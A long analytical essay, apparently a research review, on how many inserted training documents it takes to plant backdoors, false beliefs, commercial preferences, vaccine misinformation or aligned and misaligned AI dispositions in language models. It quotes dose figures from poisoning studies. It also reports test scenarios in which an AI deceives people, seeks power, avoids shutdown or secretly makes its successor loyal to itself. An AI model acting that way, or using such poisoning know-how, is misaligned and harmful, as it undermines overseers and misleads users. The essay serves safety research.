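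The threshold is a share of the training data, so at a fixed model size the dose exponent is 1. The required count is this share multiplied by the number of training tokens *N*, so it scales as *N* × *P*^−1.15. When *N* is always 20 times *P*, the two factors almost cancel, and the count falls very slightly, as *N*^−0.15. A series of compute-optimal models would then seem to need a constant count, even though each individual model needs a fixed share.

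This cancellation probably does not explain the backdoor results, since the comparisons at a fixed model size already suggested an exponent well below 1. Capacity was also less likely to be scarce in the backdoor experiments. At the 30% threshold in the 70-million-parameter model, one biography made up about 0.00009% of the training tokens. The 250 inserted documents made up 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model, which is nearly forty times as large a share, and that model had far more capacity. The model also needed to learn only a single rule from these documents, and that rule improved its predictions for hundreds of tokens in each one.

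A model might learn a disposition such as honesty as one pattern, so that thousands of varied documents all help to pass one threshold, or as a separate response for each situation, each of which has to pass the threshold by itself. Gu and colleagues showed the effect of a threshold by discarding part of their biography set, so that the remaining people appeared more often. Models with 410 million parameters reached accuracies of 24%, 37% and 40% when trained on a quarter, a half and 56% of the biographies, but stayed near zero with 62.5%. The researchers also found thresholds in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

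*Hubble* (2025) found that how well models memorised text also depended on its frequency relative to corpus size. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. A password that appeared once in the smaller corpus was memorised better than one that appeared once in the larger. Model size cannot explain the difference, because the same sizes were used for both corpora.

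Forgetting may contribute to this result. In further *Hubble* runs, models could lose sensitive text when they stopped encountering it, and Souly and colleagues saw clean training gradually weaken a backdoor even though no clean document contradicted it. If models forget between exposures, *n*₀ could rise with corpus size, because a larger corpus spreads a fixed number of documents more thinly. The backdoor experiments suggest that any such rise is slow for a simple triggered rule, but *Hubble* suggests that it may be faster for an exact passage.

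### Theories of relative size

Frequency matching also suggests that a large pretraining corpus can outweigh a small alignment dataset. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat training as the joint compression of several datasets. In their model, the probability of a response is its average probability across the datasets, weighted by dataset size. If all *n* alignment examples contain response A and all *M* pretraining examples contain response B, the probability of A is again *n*/(*n* + *M*).

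Ji and colleagues then prove that training on a small amount of further data changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes on the order of 10,000 times more. The proof assumes that responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

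Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. In tests on TinyLlama, an open model with published checkpoints, the desired behaviour initially declined faster in checkpoints that had seen more pretraining data. This is consistent with a larger corpus having a stronger influence on the model's behaviour. But pretraining grew only from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not measure how many alignment examples would have offset the increase.

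Ji and colleagues also found that models trained on more positive examples started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse after training on negative ones. If only dataset size mattered, a model trained on 10,000 positive examples should have held up better against 500 negative ones than a model trained on 1,000. They argue that additional alignment training moves a model further from its pretraining distribution, so it returns more quickly. Whatever the cause, order clearly matters here, and a formula that adds up documents without regard to when the model saw them cannot capture that effect.

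Halder and colleagues' theory of how inserted text harms a model's predictions on clean text begins with a model that trains to completion. If a share ε of the training data is poisoned, the training loss is (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss, and for small ε the best parameters move a distance proportional to ε. Since the clean loss was at its minimum, where the curve is flat, it rises with the square of that distance. Multiplying the poisoned share by ten therefore does about a hundred times the damage. They prove that when losses are smooth and have a well-defined minimum, the damage can grow only as whole-number powers of ε, and that the leading power is normally two.

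Their own pretraining runs, with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, did not fit this baseline. The fitted power was fractional, changed during training and, at the end of the planned training budget, increased with model size. To explain fractional powers, Halder and colleagues consider data in which rare examples carry much of the information, and a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples. Raising the limit preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. If the clean error shrinks as the limit to the power −β and the poison's influence grows as the limit to the power γ, the two balance when

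**damage ∝ ε^(2β ÷ (β + γ))**

This power is below two and need not be a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the limit in a language model, because a partly trained model has not yet learned the directions in which the loss is almost flat. They acknowledge that the link to real training depends on hypotheses they have not established.

The part of their theory most relevant to dose is a regression model in which each training example affects just one dimension, chosen at random. With *D* examples and *d* dimensions, each dimension gets an average of ε*D*/*d* poisoned examples, where ε*D* is the total number of poisoned examples. The actual number varies across dimensions according to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events.

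Suppose there are 1 million dimensions and 10 million examples, of which 0.1% are poisoned. Each dimension has about ten clean examples, and only about one dimension in a hundred has any poisoned example. There, one poisoned example can have a large effect because there is little clean data to outweigh it. With 10 billion examples and the same poisoned share, every dimension has about ten poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so the poison is heavily diluted. For one choice of tail heaviness, damage grows as the square root of the poisoned share, ε, when data are sparse and in direct proportion to ε when they are ample.

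A dimension in this model is much like a context in the frequency-matching formula. A few documents can dominate where clean data are scarce, but their effect depends on their share where clean data are plentiful. The analogy is limited because Halder and colleagues scatter poison over dimensions at random, whereas someone who writes inserted documents chooses their subject. Documents concentrated on one context can make up a large share of the data there even if they are a negligible part of the whole corpus.

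### Which documents compete

To use the dose formula for a disposition, a developer would have to estimate *M*. Searching the corpus for similar wording will not provide that estimate, because *M* depends on which contexts the model treats as alike. If the model generalises from stories about honest accountants to questions about medicine, inserted documents about accountancy will raise the probability of an honest answer in a medical conversation. Clean documents about dishonest salespeople may lower it in the same way. Generalisation therefore increases both *n* and *M*, and whether it reduces the required dose depends on whether the inserted or the clean documents generalise more strongly.

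Models may also learn what kind of speaker is producing the text. Earlier work that Krestnikov cites connects truthfulness in language models to such personas in the pretraining data. A model that distinguishes a careful scientist from a fraudster doesn't have to average their habits, because other cues in the document show which of them is speaking. For an AI assistant, the inserted documents might then compete mainly with documents that portray AI assistants, and most descriptions of human dishonesty would matter little.

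This could change the required dose considerably. Suppose only 20,000 of the 1 million competing documents in the earlier example involve AI assistants. If the model keeps assistants entirely separate from other speakers, a 10% target requires about 2,200 inserted documents instead of 111,000. The requirement would still grow with the corpus if the number of documents about AI assistants grew too. But if the inserted documents describe a character who appears nowhere else, *M* is zero whenever the model speaks as that character, and the character's name works like a trigger.

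## Shifting a preference that has no trigger

A preference between two rival companies lies somewhere between a backdoor and a disposition such as honesty. It shows in answers to ordinary questions, without a planted trigger, but only when the questions are about those companies. The clean data may also contain text that favours either company, and some of that text could counteract the inserted documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues implanted such preferences during pretraining, testing three shares of inserted documents in corpora of five sizes.

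They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for a range of reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They mixed 40 of these examples into the pretraining data and kept the other 20 for testing.

Graf and colleagues measured a preference by comparing the probability a model gave to a test answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company. Models trained only on clean data scored between 52% and 55%, so they had little preference. The effect of the inserted text is the rise in score over the clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

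### The results arranged by count

Graf and colleagues report these effects by share. The table below arranges them by number of inserted tokens, which is the share times the corpus size (40 tokens per parameter). The last column gives the effect that remained after supervised fine-tuning.

| Inserted tokens | Parameters | Share | Effect in base model | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
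| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
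| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the effect rises almost steadily with the number of inserted tokens up to about 2.6 million and then levels off. Corpus share predicts the effect much less well. At a share of 0.001%, the effect ranges from +3.0 in the smallest model to +11.2 in the largest, which trained on 20 times as many inserted tokens.

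The clearest comparison is between two models that trained on similar numbers of inserted tokens at very different corpus shares. The 65-million-parameter model trained on 260,000 (0.01% of its corpus), and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on 284,000 (0.001% of its corpus), and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The second corpus was eleven times as large, but the additional clean data did not weaken the effect.

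Another pair of results suggests the opposite. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 inserted tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points with 520,000. Judging by how quickly the effect rises elsewhere in the table, the extra 80,000 tokens would account for less than one point of the gap. The rest could be due to dilution, since the larger model's corpus was almost nine times as large, or to noise.

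### A rough dose exponent

The table also allows an estimate of the dose needed for an 11-point shift at each model size. If the effect rises in proportion to the logarithm of the dose between two tested doses, the required doses are about 380,000, 220,000, 350,000, 270,000 and 490,000 tokens, from the smallest model to the largest. The last two are small extrapolations, because they lie slightly below the lowest dose tested at those sizes.

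These figures show no steady trend over a twentyfold range of corpus size. A power law fitted to them has an exponent of about 0.08, or about 0.2 if the target is 15 points. With only five uneven data points, either estimate could easily be wrong by several tenths, but an exponent of 1 would have required the dose to grow twentyfold.

As in the backdoor experiments, model size grew with the corpus, so the fitted exponent may be too low. If the model-size exponent *b* were 0.3, *a* would be about 0.4 instead of 0.08. Graf and colleagues did not train models of the same size on corpora of different sizes, which would have helped to separate the effects of model size and corpus size.

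### Why the effect looks stable at high shares

Graf and colleagues describe the effect in base models as "roughly stable across scale", particularly at the higher shares. At 0.1%, it stays between +18.6 and +20.7 at every size. One would expect this if the share determined the strength of the preference, and a developer could take it as a reason to scale the dose with the corpus.

A more likely explanation is that the effect had already reached its maximum in every model. At a share of 0.1%, even the smallest model trained on 2.6 million inserted tokens, which is about where the effect levels off in the table. The largest trained on 52 million, and its preference shifted by almost exactly the same amount. At 0.001%, where the models were still well short of the maximum, the effect almost quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest.

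Even the most strongly affected models favoured the promoted company in only about 74% of comparisons, possibly because the inserted text was very repetitive. The 40 examples that Graf and colleagues wrote average 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so one pass through them takes about 2,000 tokens. The lowest dose in the table therefore repeats each example about 13 times, the effect levels off at about 1,300 repetitions, and the highest dose repeats each example 26,000 times. After a thousand repetitions, a model has probably learned all it can from the same 40 answers, and a more varied set might have produced a larger shift.

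So the counts in the table measure exposures, and every run used 40 distinct examples. Training on 260,000 tokens of varied text would be a different kind of dose, and the table does not show whether its effect would be larger or smaller.

Saturation also makes a second comparison less informative. Graf and colleagues tested three layouts for the inserted text: a labelled conversation, a question and answer with short labels, and plain prose with no labels. In base models, each layout shifted the preference by 17 to 21 points. But they tested the layouts only at 0.1%, where the effect was already near its maximum, so one layout could still need a much larger dose than another to reach that level.

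### How much competition the preference faced

Three pairs of companies are a small sample, and none is a strong test of the effect of competing documents. The clean models were nearly indifferent, so their training data either contained little about which company was better or favoured both about equally. Direct comparisons of Citroën with Renault are presumably rare in a general web corpus. In the competing-documents formula, *M* may have been small enough that the minimum number of exposures determined the dose, as it does for a backdoor.

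The experiment therefore shows that an approximately fixed count can work without an artificial trigger. It is weaker evidence about honesty, which faces far more competing text. A stronger test would promote the less popular member of a pair that people compare very often, and would vary the amount of clean text favoring the more popular one.

### After supervised fine-tuning

The base-model results matter to a developer only if the preference survives post-training. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model on chat and safety examples that contained none of the inserted text. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, the next two in size kept 28% and 25%, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%.

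The losses were also large at lower shares. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 21% of its shift at 0.001% and 18% at 0.01%. The three smallest models kept 60% or more at the lowest share, but their shift was small to begin with.

After fine-tuning, a larger dose made no clear difference in the larger models. Raising the dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 520,000 to 52 million tokens changed the remaining effect from +2.3 to +2.6 points. In the smallest model, a hundredfold increase still raised the remaining effect from +1.8 to +7.4. For a target shift of 5 points after fine-tuning, 260,000 tokens would have been enough at 65 million parameters, but no dose tested would have been enough at 709 million or 1.3 billion. A dose exponent cannot be calculated for that target because the required dose at the larger sizes is unknown and may not exist.

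These remaining effects are small enough for chance to matter. In the 260-million-parameter model, for example, the middle dose left a smaller effect than either of the other two. Graf and colleagues tested base models in the same layout as the inserted text but fine-tuned models in a chat layout, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of layout. The effect of the unlabelled text shrank the most in the largest model, from +18.2 to −0.3 points, while short question-and-answer labels left an effect of +2.2 points.

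The trend with model size is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues suspected in their triggered agents, where larger models seemed to retain the planted behaviour better. One possible reason is that fine-tuning examples almost never contain a rare trigger, whereas chat data train a model on many ordinary questions, including comparisons. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

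Beliefs about vaccines probably face much more competition than preferences between car makers. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the increase appeared in response to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

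This experiment used 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which made up 0.001% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues still found a clear effect from a backdoor at the same share and corpus size. Because both experiments used only one corpus size, we cannot tell from either whether the document count or the share mattered.

The share of the whole corpus may also understate how prominent the inserted articles were within their subject. If the corpus contained 10 million tokens of accurate text about vaccines, the inserted million would be about 9% of all the training text on vaccines. To measure how much the accurate text weakened the effect of the inserted articles, we would need to know the actual amount of vaccine text and run a second experiment that varied it.

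### Implanting beliefs by fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Researchers have varied the number of documents more systematically when implanting false beliefs in finished assistant models. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers then train an existing assistant on them. If the method works, the assistant uses the claim wherever it is relevant, without needing a trigger.

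*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted claims one at a time, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The paper tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 250,000 to 20 million tokens in total. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens.

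Slocum and colleagues' standard method adds one ordinary web page for each synthetic document. If they kept that mix at every dose, synthetic documents always made up half of the fine-tuning documents. Belief still rose with the count, so a share of one half was not enough by itself. The smaller doses also meant fewer training steps, and the experiment does not separate the effect of document count from that of training steps. Even 20 million tokens are a minute share of the model's total training data, including pretraining.

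The number of documents required depended on how plausible the claim was. By 10,000 documents, models readily endorsed subtle technical falsehoods and false accounts of recent events when asked about them directly. For claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, belief continued to grow up to 40,000 documents. The probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

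Slocum and colleagues found that a contested belief takes more documents to instill, as expected if competing text raises the required dose. A model's earlier training data contains many passages that agree with the true law of gravity and few that describe a particular golfer's career decisions. However, the model was trained on those passages before the fine-tuning began, and the study did not vary how many there were. The results therefore don't show whether the required number of documents grows in proportion to the competing text.

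### Diluting and repeating the documents

Slocum and colleagues ran a more direct test by keeping the number of synthetic documents fixed at 8,000 and adding unrelated web text. The belief survived, but traces of the claim in the model's internal activations on unrelated text became weaker. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) also found that unrelated data weakened such traces in models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but in some cases it also made the model worse at learning the intended material. Adding unrelated text can therefore reduce the effect of a fixed number of documents, even when that text does not contradict the claim.

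Adding clean data can also have the opposite effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model learns the trait from them. With 10,000 inserted examples, a preference for owls rose only when the examples contained a trigger name and the researchers added clean examples. If the effect depended only on the count of inserted examples, or only on their share, adding clean examples would not have increased it. The effect may be peculiar to lists of numbers that never mention the trait. Since the preference did not rise without the trigger name, the result offers little help to someone trying to instil a general preference.

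Slocum and colleagues also examined repetition, which was a weakness of the company experiment. They held the number of training steps constant and used fewer distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. For the more plausible claims, substantially reducing the number of distinct documents did not reduce belief. For one implausible claim, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's endorsement rate from 80% to 50%.

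With the number of documents held at 40,000, changing how many distinct prompts had generated them made little difference on direct questions. But models trained on documents from more varied prompts were much better at applying the claim to tasks and estimates that depended on it only indirectly. An experimenter who tested only direct recall would conclude that a narrow set of documents was a sufficient dose.

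### Sudden changes and broader habits

Belief can change abruptly as the dose grows. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text in which varying shares gave false answers to factual questions. The models' preferences often stayed level for a long time and then switched quickly to the false answers. When all the training text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens.

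That is a tenth of the lower estimate from Slocum and colleagues, but a first visible shift is a much weaker outcome than a belief the model applies in conversation. The sudden switches may also come partly from the measure. Krestnikov's arithmetic results showed that a test of which answer a model prefers can change sharply while the underlying probabilities change gradually. Either way, an experimenter who stopped while the results were still flat could wrongly conclude that a dose slightly below the required one had no effect.

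Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, varied the dose while teaching a model a general habit rather than a single belief. They wanted the model to treat any fact stated in a marked place in the prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on synthetic documents about many false facts, each stated in that place, and then gave it new facts there. The marked place works somewhat like a trigger, so the habit is not a pure disposition, but the model has to generalise well beyond the facts in its training data.

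In one experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained only on synthetic documents about 40 facts, so these documents made up 100% of the training data at every dose. The untrained model acted on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt in 8% of responses. After training, the rate was 21% with either one or ten documents per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500 (20,000 documents in total).

Adding facts helped much more than adding documents about the same facts. With 100 documents for each of 100 facts, 10,000 in total, the model showed belief in 65% of responses to simple questions about new facts. With 100 documents for each of 10,000 facts, a million in total, the figure was 86%. The larger runs probably benefited from a different training mix, and the test questions differed, so the 32% and 65% are not strictly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a habit meant to apply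 in many situations depends more on how many different situations the training data covers than on how many documents cover each one.

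## Changing how an AI assistant behaves

The habit Sutradhar and Roger taught still depended on a marked place in the prompt. Tice and colleagues tried to change how a model behaves whenever it acts as an AI assistant. They wanted it to choose aligned actions (roughly, those its developers would endorse) over deceiving people, gathering power or avoiding shutdown. Their experiment directly tests whether pretraining text can shift a disposition, but they tried only large doses.

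The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Some also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as research papers, news articles and film plots. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of these documents and the misaligned action in the other. Both sets also explain why the AI avoided the alternative.

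The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow the official specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The score is the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Random guessing would give 50%. The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no documents cover them.

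Without synthetic documents, the base model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions. Aligned documents reduced this to 9%, and misaligned documents raised it to 51%.

### Converting the dose

The full collection holds 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, an average of 736 tokens per document. A model that received one set throughout training saw 5 billion of these tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. Together, these tokens make up roughly 7.5 million documents.

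The smallest dose was 500 million tokens, or about 680,000 documents at the same average length. That is about 1,200 times as much text as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. The document count is less certain than the token count, because documents in the midtraining part of the collection may be longer. OpenAI later trained on 230,000 documents from that part, which it put at about 340 million tokens, or nearly 1,500 tokens each. At that length, 500 million tokens would be about 340,000 documents.

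Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest dose that works, and they list as an open question whether a fixed quantity is enough. The factor of 1,200 therefore does not mean that a disposition needs 1,200 times as much text as a backdoor.

Spread evenly over the 2,671 situations, the smallest dose is 130 to 250 documents per situation. That is close to the number that plants a single backdoor, so it may have been enough to teach the model a separate response to each situation. But the model must have learned something that carried over to new situations, because misaligned choices on the textbook questions fell just as sharply with aligned documents throughout training, from 40% to 6%. How far it carried over is less clear, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions on similar themes.

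### Equal doses with unequal effects

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. Continued pretraining here means a short extra stage after midtraining. The last column shows results without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant).

| Inserted documents | Inserted tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
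| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The aligned and misaligned documents inserted throughout training had nearly the same count and share, yet the aligned set moved the base model by 36 points and the misaligned set by only 6. On the textbook questions, the misaligned set had no effect. Neither count nor share can explain the difference, because neither measures what the documents contain.

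The competing-documents formula also predicts the wrong result here, even though it accounts for which response a document supports. Suppose the clean data contain the equivalent of *T* relevant documents, 44.7% of them on the misaligned side. If adding 7.5 million aligned documents reduces misaligned choices to 9.2%, *T* must be about 1.9 million. Adding 7.5 million misaligned documents instead should then raise misaligned choices to 89%, but the actual figure was 51%.

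Part of the mismatch may come from the test, since the formula predicts probabilities, and a count of choices can change more sharply than the probabilities do. The rest of the training data may also favour sensible answers in ways that a count of documents about AI would not measure. The misaligned set had a much larger effect when it appeared only in midtraining, so the documents alone cannot explain its weak effect when it appeared throughout training.

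Over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, that model became markedly less misaligned, even though misaligned documents still made up 1% of its data. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up and have no explanation. They trained one model for each condition, and their error bars cover only the wording of the prompts, so they cannot say how much another run would differ.

### The same text at different stages

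The models trained with documents throughout and those trained with documents only in midtraining had the same midtraining mix, so they differed only in the 5 billion synthetic tokens added to pretraining. Those tokens increased the document count elevenfold and left the share in midtraining at 1%, but they did not shift the base models' behavior further. Aligned documents reduced misaligned choices to 9.2% with the extra tokens and 6.0% without them.

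The misaligned documents raised the rate to 67% without the extra text but to only 51% with it, so adding documents did not always strengthen the effect. Saturation could explain equal results from the two doses, but not a weaker result from the larger one. Tokens inserted early in a long pretraining run evidently had little effect by the end, or even counteracted the later ones.

In continued pretraining, the same 500 million tokens made up half of a billion-token stage, and replayed midtraining text made up the other half. Their share of that stage was fifty times their share of midtraining, but their count and their share of all base-model tokens (0.09%) stayed the same. Misaligned choices fell further with aligned documents, from 6.0% to 0.9%, and rose further with misaligned ones, from 67.2% to 73.5%.

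This result could reflect local share, recency or both, because the continued-pretraining stage also came last and almost no clean text followed the inserted documents. The advantage disappeared when Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on a corpus with AI discourse removed, where the figures were 2.3% for midtraining and 2.8% for continued pretraining.

The order changed again after post-training, in which all the models went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) and then preference training. The model with aligned documents throughout finished at 13.2%, the one with continued pretraining at 15.2%, and the midtraining-only model at 24.2%, compared with 34.9% for the model with no inserted documents. A system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered the first three to 9.3%, 9.4% and 13.8%, respectively.

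These figures could mean that one-eleventh of the text gives almost the whole benefit if it comes late enough. They could also reflect chance, particularly the two-point gap between the best two models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were more robust when safety data appeared earlier in training. That finding fits the strong result for inserting the text throughout training, but not the good result for inserting it latest.

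Post-training made all three aligned models worse than they had been as base models. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout finished at 26.9%, below the model with no inserted documents. Its 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents therefore moved the assistant in the opposite direction from their content. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target.

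The differences that remained after post-training mostly lasted through further training. Tice and colleagues trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice examples, more text than the smallest dose, and misalignment rates generally did not change. Based on Ji and colleagues' results, they had expected the assistants to move somewhat back towards their pretrained behaviour, but this did not happen.

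### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues also tried the opposite approach and filtered the clean data. Their blocklist searched for terms such as names of AI laboratories, and mentions of robots or other intelligent machines together with negative words. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, or 46.5 billion tokens. They replaced this text with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

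Filtering alone reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. The next table shows the effect of filtering when the training data also contained aligned documents.

| Aligned documents | Base, unfiltered | Base, filtered | Post-trained, unfiltered | Post-trained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 30.9% | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
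| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.9% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 11.9% |

Tice and colleagues call the gains from combining the two methods marginal and doubt they justify the effort of filtering. If removing billions of competing tokens has little effect, the share among competing documents might seem unimportant for this disposition.

One problem with that conclusion is that most of the flagged text probably did not favour misaligned conduct. Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to miss as little as possible, so it also flagged a great deal of harmless text, including technical articles on machine learning. If all 46.5 billion flagged tokens had favoured misaligned conduct, the 5 billion aligned tokens in pretraining would have been under 10% of the relevant text. The formula would then predict aligned choices about 10% of the time, but the model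 made them 91% of the time. The flagged text must also have included some favourable descriptions of AI, which would have pushed the model towards aligned choices.

The other problem is that a rate near zero has little room to fall, so reductions measured in percentage points look small. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points when there were no aligned documents and by 5 when they appeared throughout training. But it divided the odds (misaligned choices divided by aligned ones) by 1.8 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, and by 2.7 when aligned documents appeared only in midtraining. Measured by odds, filtering helped the base models at least as much when aligned documents were present as when they were absent.

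The continued-pretraining models are an exception to the pattern, because filtering roughly tripled their odds of a misaligned choice. But both rates are below 3%, and a different training run could easily reverse their order. After post-training, filtering changed the rate of misaligned choices by no more than about 4 points in any row, and in one row it raised the rate. The results are compatible with competing text having a modest effect that large doses of aligned documents mostly hide.

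Some direct evidence suggests that the doses were larger than necessary. Tice and colleagues tested models every 2,000 steps (8.4 billion tokens) during midtraining and found that most reached their final rates early. The first 8.4 billion tokens contain only about 84 million synthetic ones. But midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions in the format of the test, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was higher near the start. Both could have contributed to an early change in the score.

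An experimenter would have to repeat the filtering comparison at much smaller doses, such as 5 million and 50 million tokens, to find out whether competing text matters. If filtering reduced the dose needed to reach a given score, the share among competing documents would matter.

### What the documents describe

The content of the aligned documents made a large difference. In a further experiment on filtered corpora, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents with fiction. One version used 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a loyal AI companion (881 million tokens). Another used 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name (346 million tokens). Both did much less to reduce misaligned choices than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents.

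The stories with an AI companion average about 169,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. They were a larger dose than the scenario documents in tokens, but contained only about one-hundredth as many documents. Most words in a novel concern plot and scenery, so the stories contained far less text about the AI's choices than either unit suggests. This is a simpler explanation for the scenario documents' advantage than that documents are the better unit. The scenario documents also described the situations used in the test, and Tice and colleagues think this similarity may be the main reason the scenario documents worked better.

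The models hardly differed on a broader measure of character, the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, such as agreeableness and openness. The documents may have taught a fairly narrow disposition about high-stakes AI scenarios.

OpenAI found a similar limit in a larger model. In March 2026, its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training two versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One version trained on aligned documents and the other on misaligned documents from the same collection, each for about 340 million tokens with no other text mixed in. OpenAI then gave both versions, and a third trained on no such documents, the same reasoning training and no safety training.

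On the scenario questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic tests, this order did not hold. In most of the chat tests, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, the misaligned version did better than the aligned one. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

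OpenAI says 340 million tokens may be too few. That is possible, but the same dose did shift answers to the scenario questions, and the synthetic documents made up 100% of their training stage. More text of the same kind might strengthen the effect on those questions without extending it to other behavior. OpenAI also suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which would explain why opposite documents had similar effects. If so, the amount of text about alignment could affect chat behavior even when the conduct it describes does not.

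### Bad examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example can also change a model's general conduct. For instance, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice may start to give harmful or power-hungry answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It requires no trigger in the prompt. A few thousand examples can produce it, so researchers can easily vary the dose.

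In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect data in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once the incorrect examples made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data, or 1,500 to 4,500 examples. But an internal pattern of activity that the researchers associate with a misaligned persona appeared at 5%, or 300 examples, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

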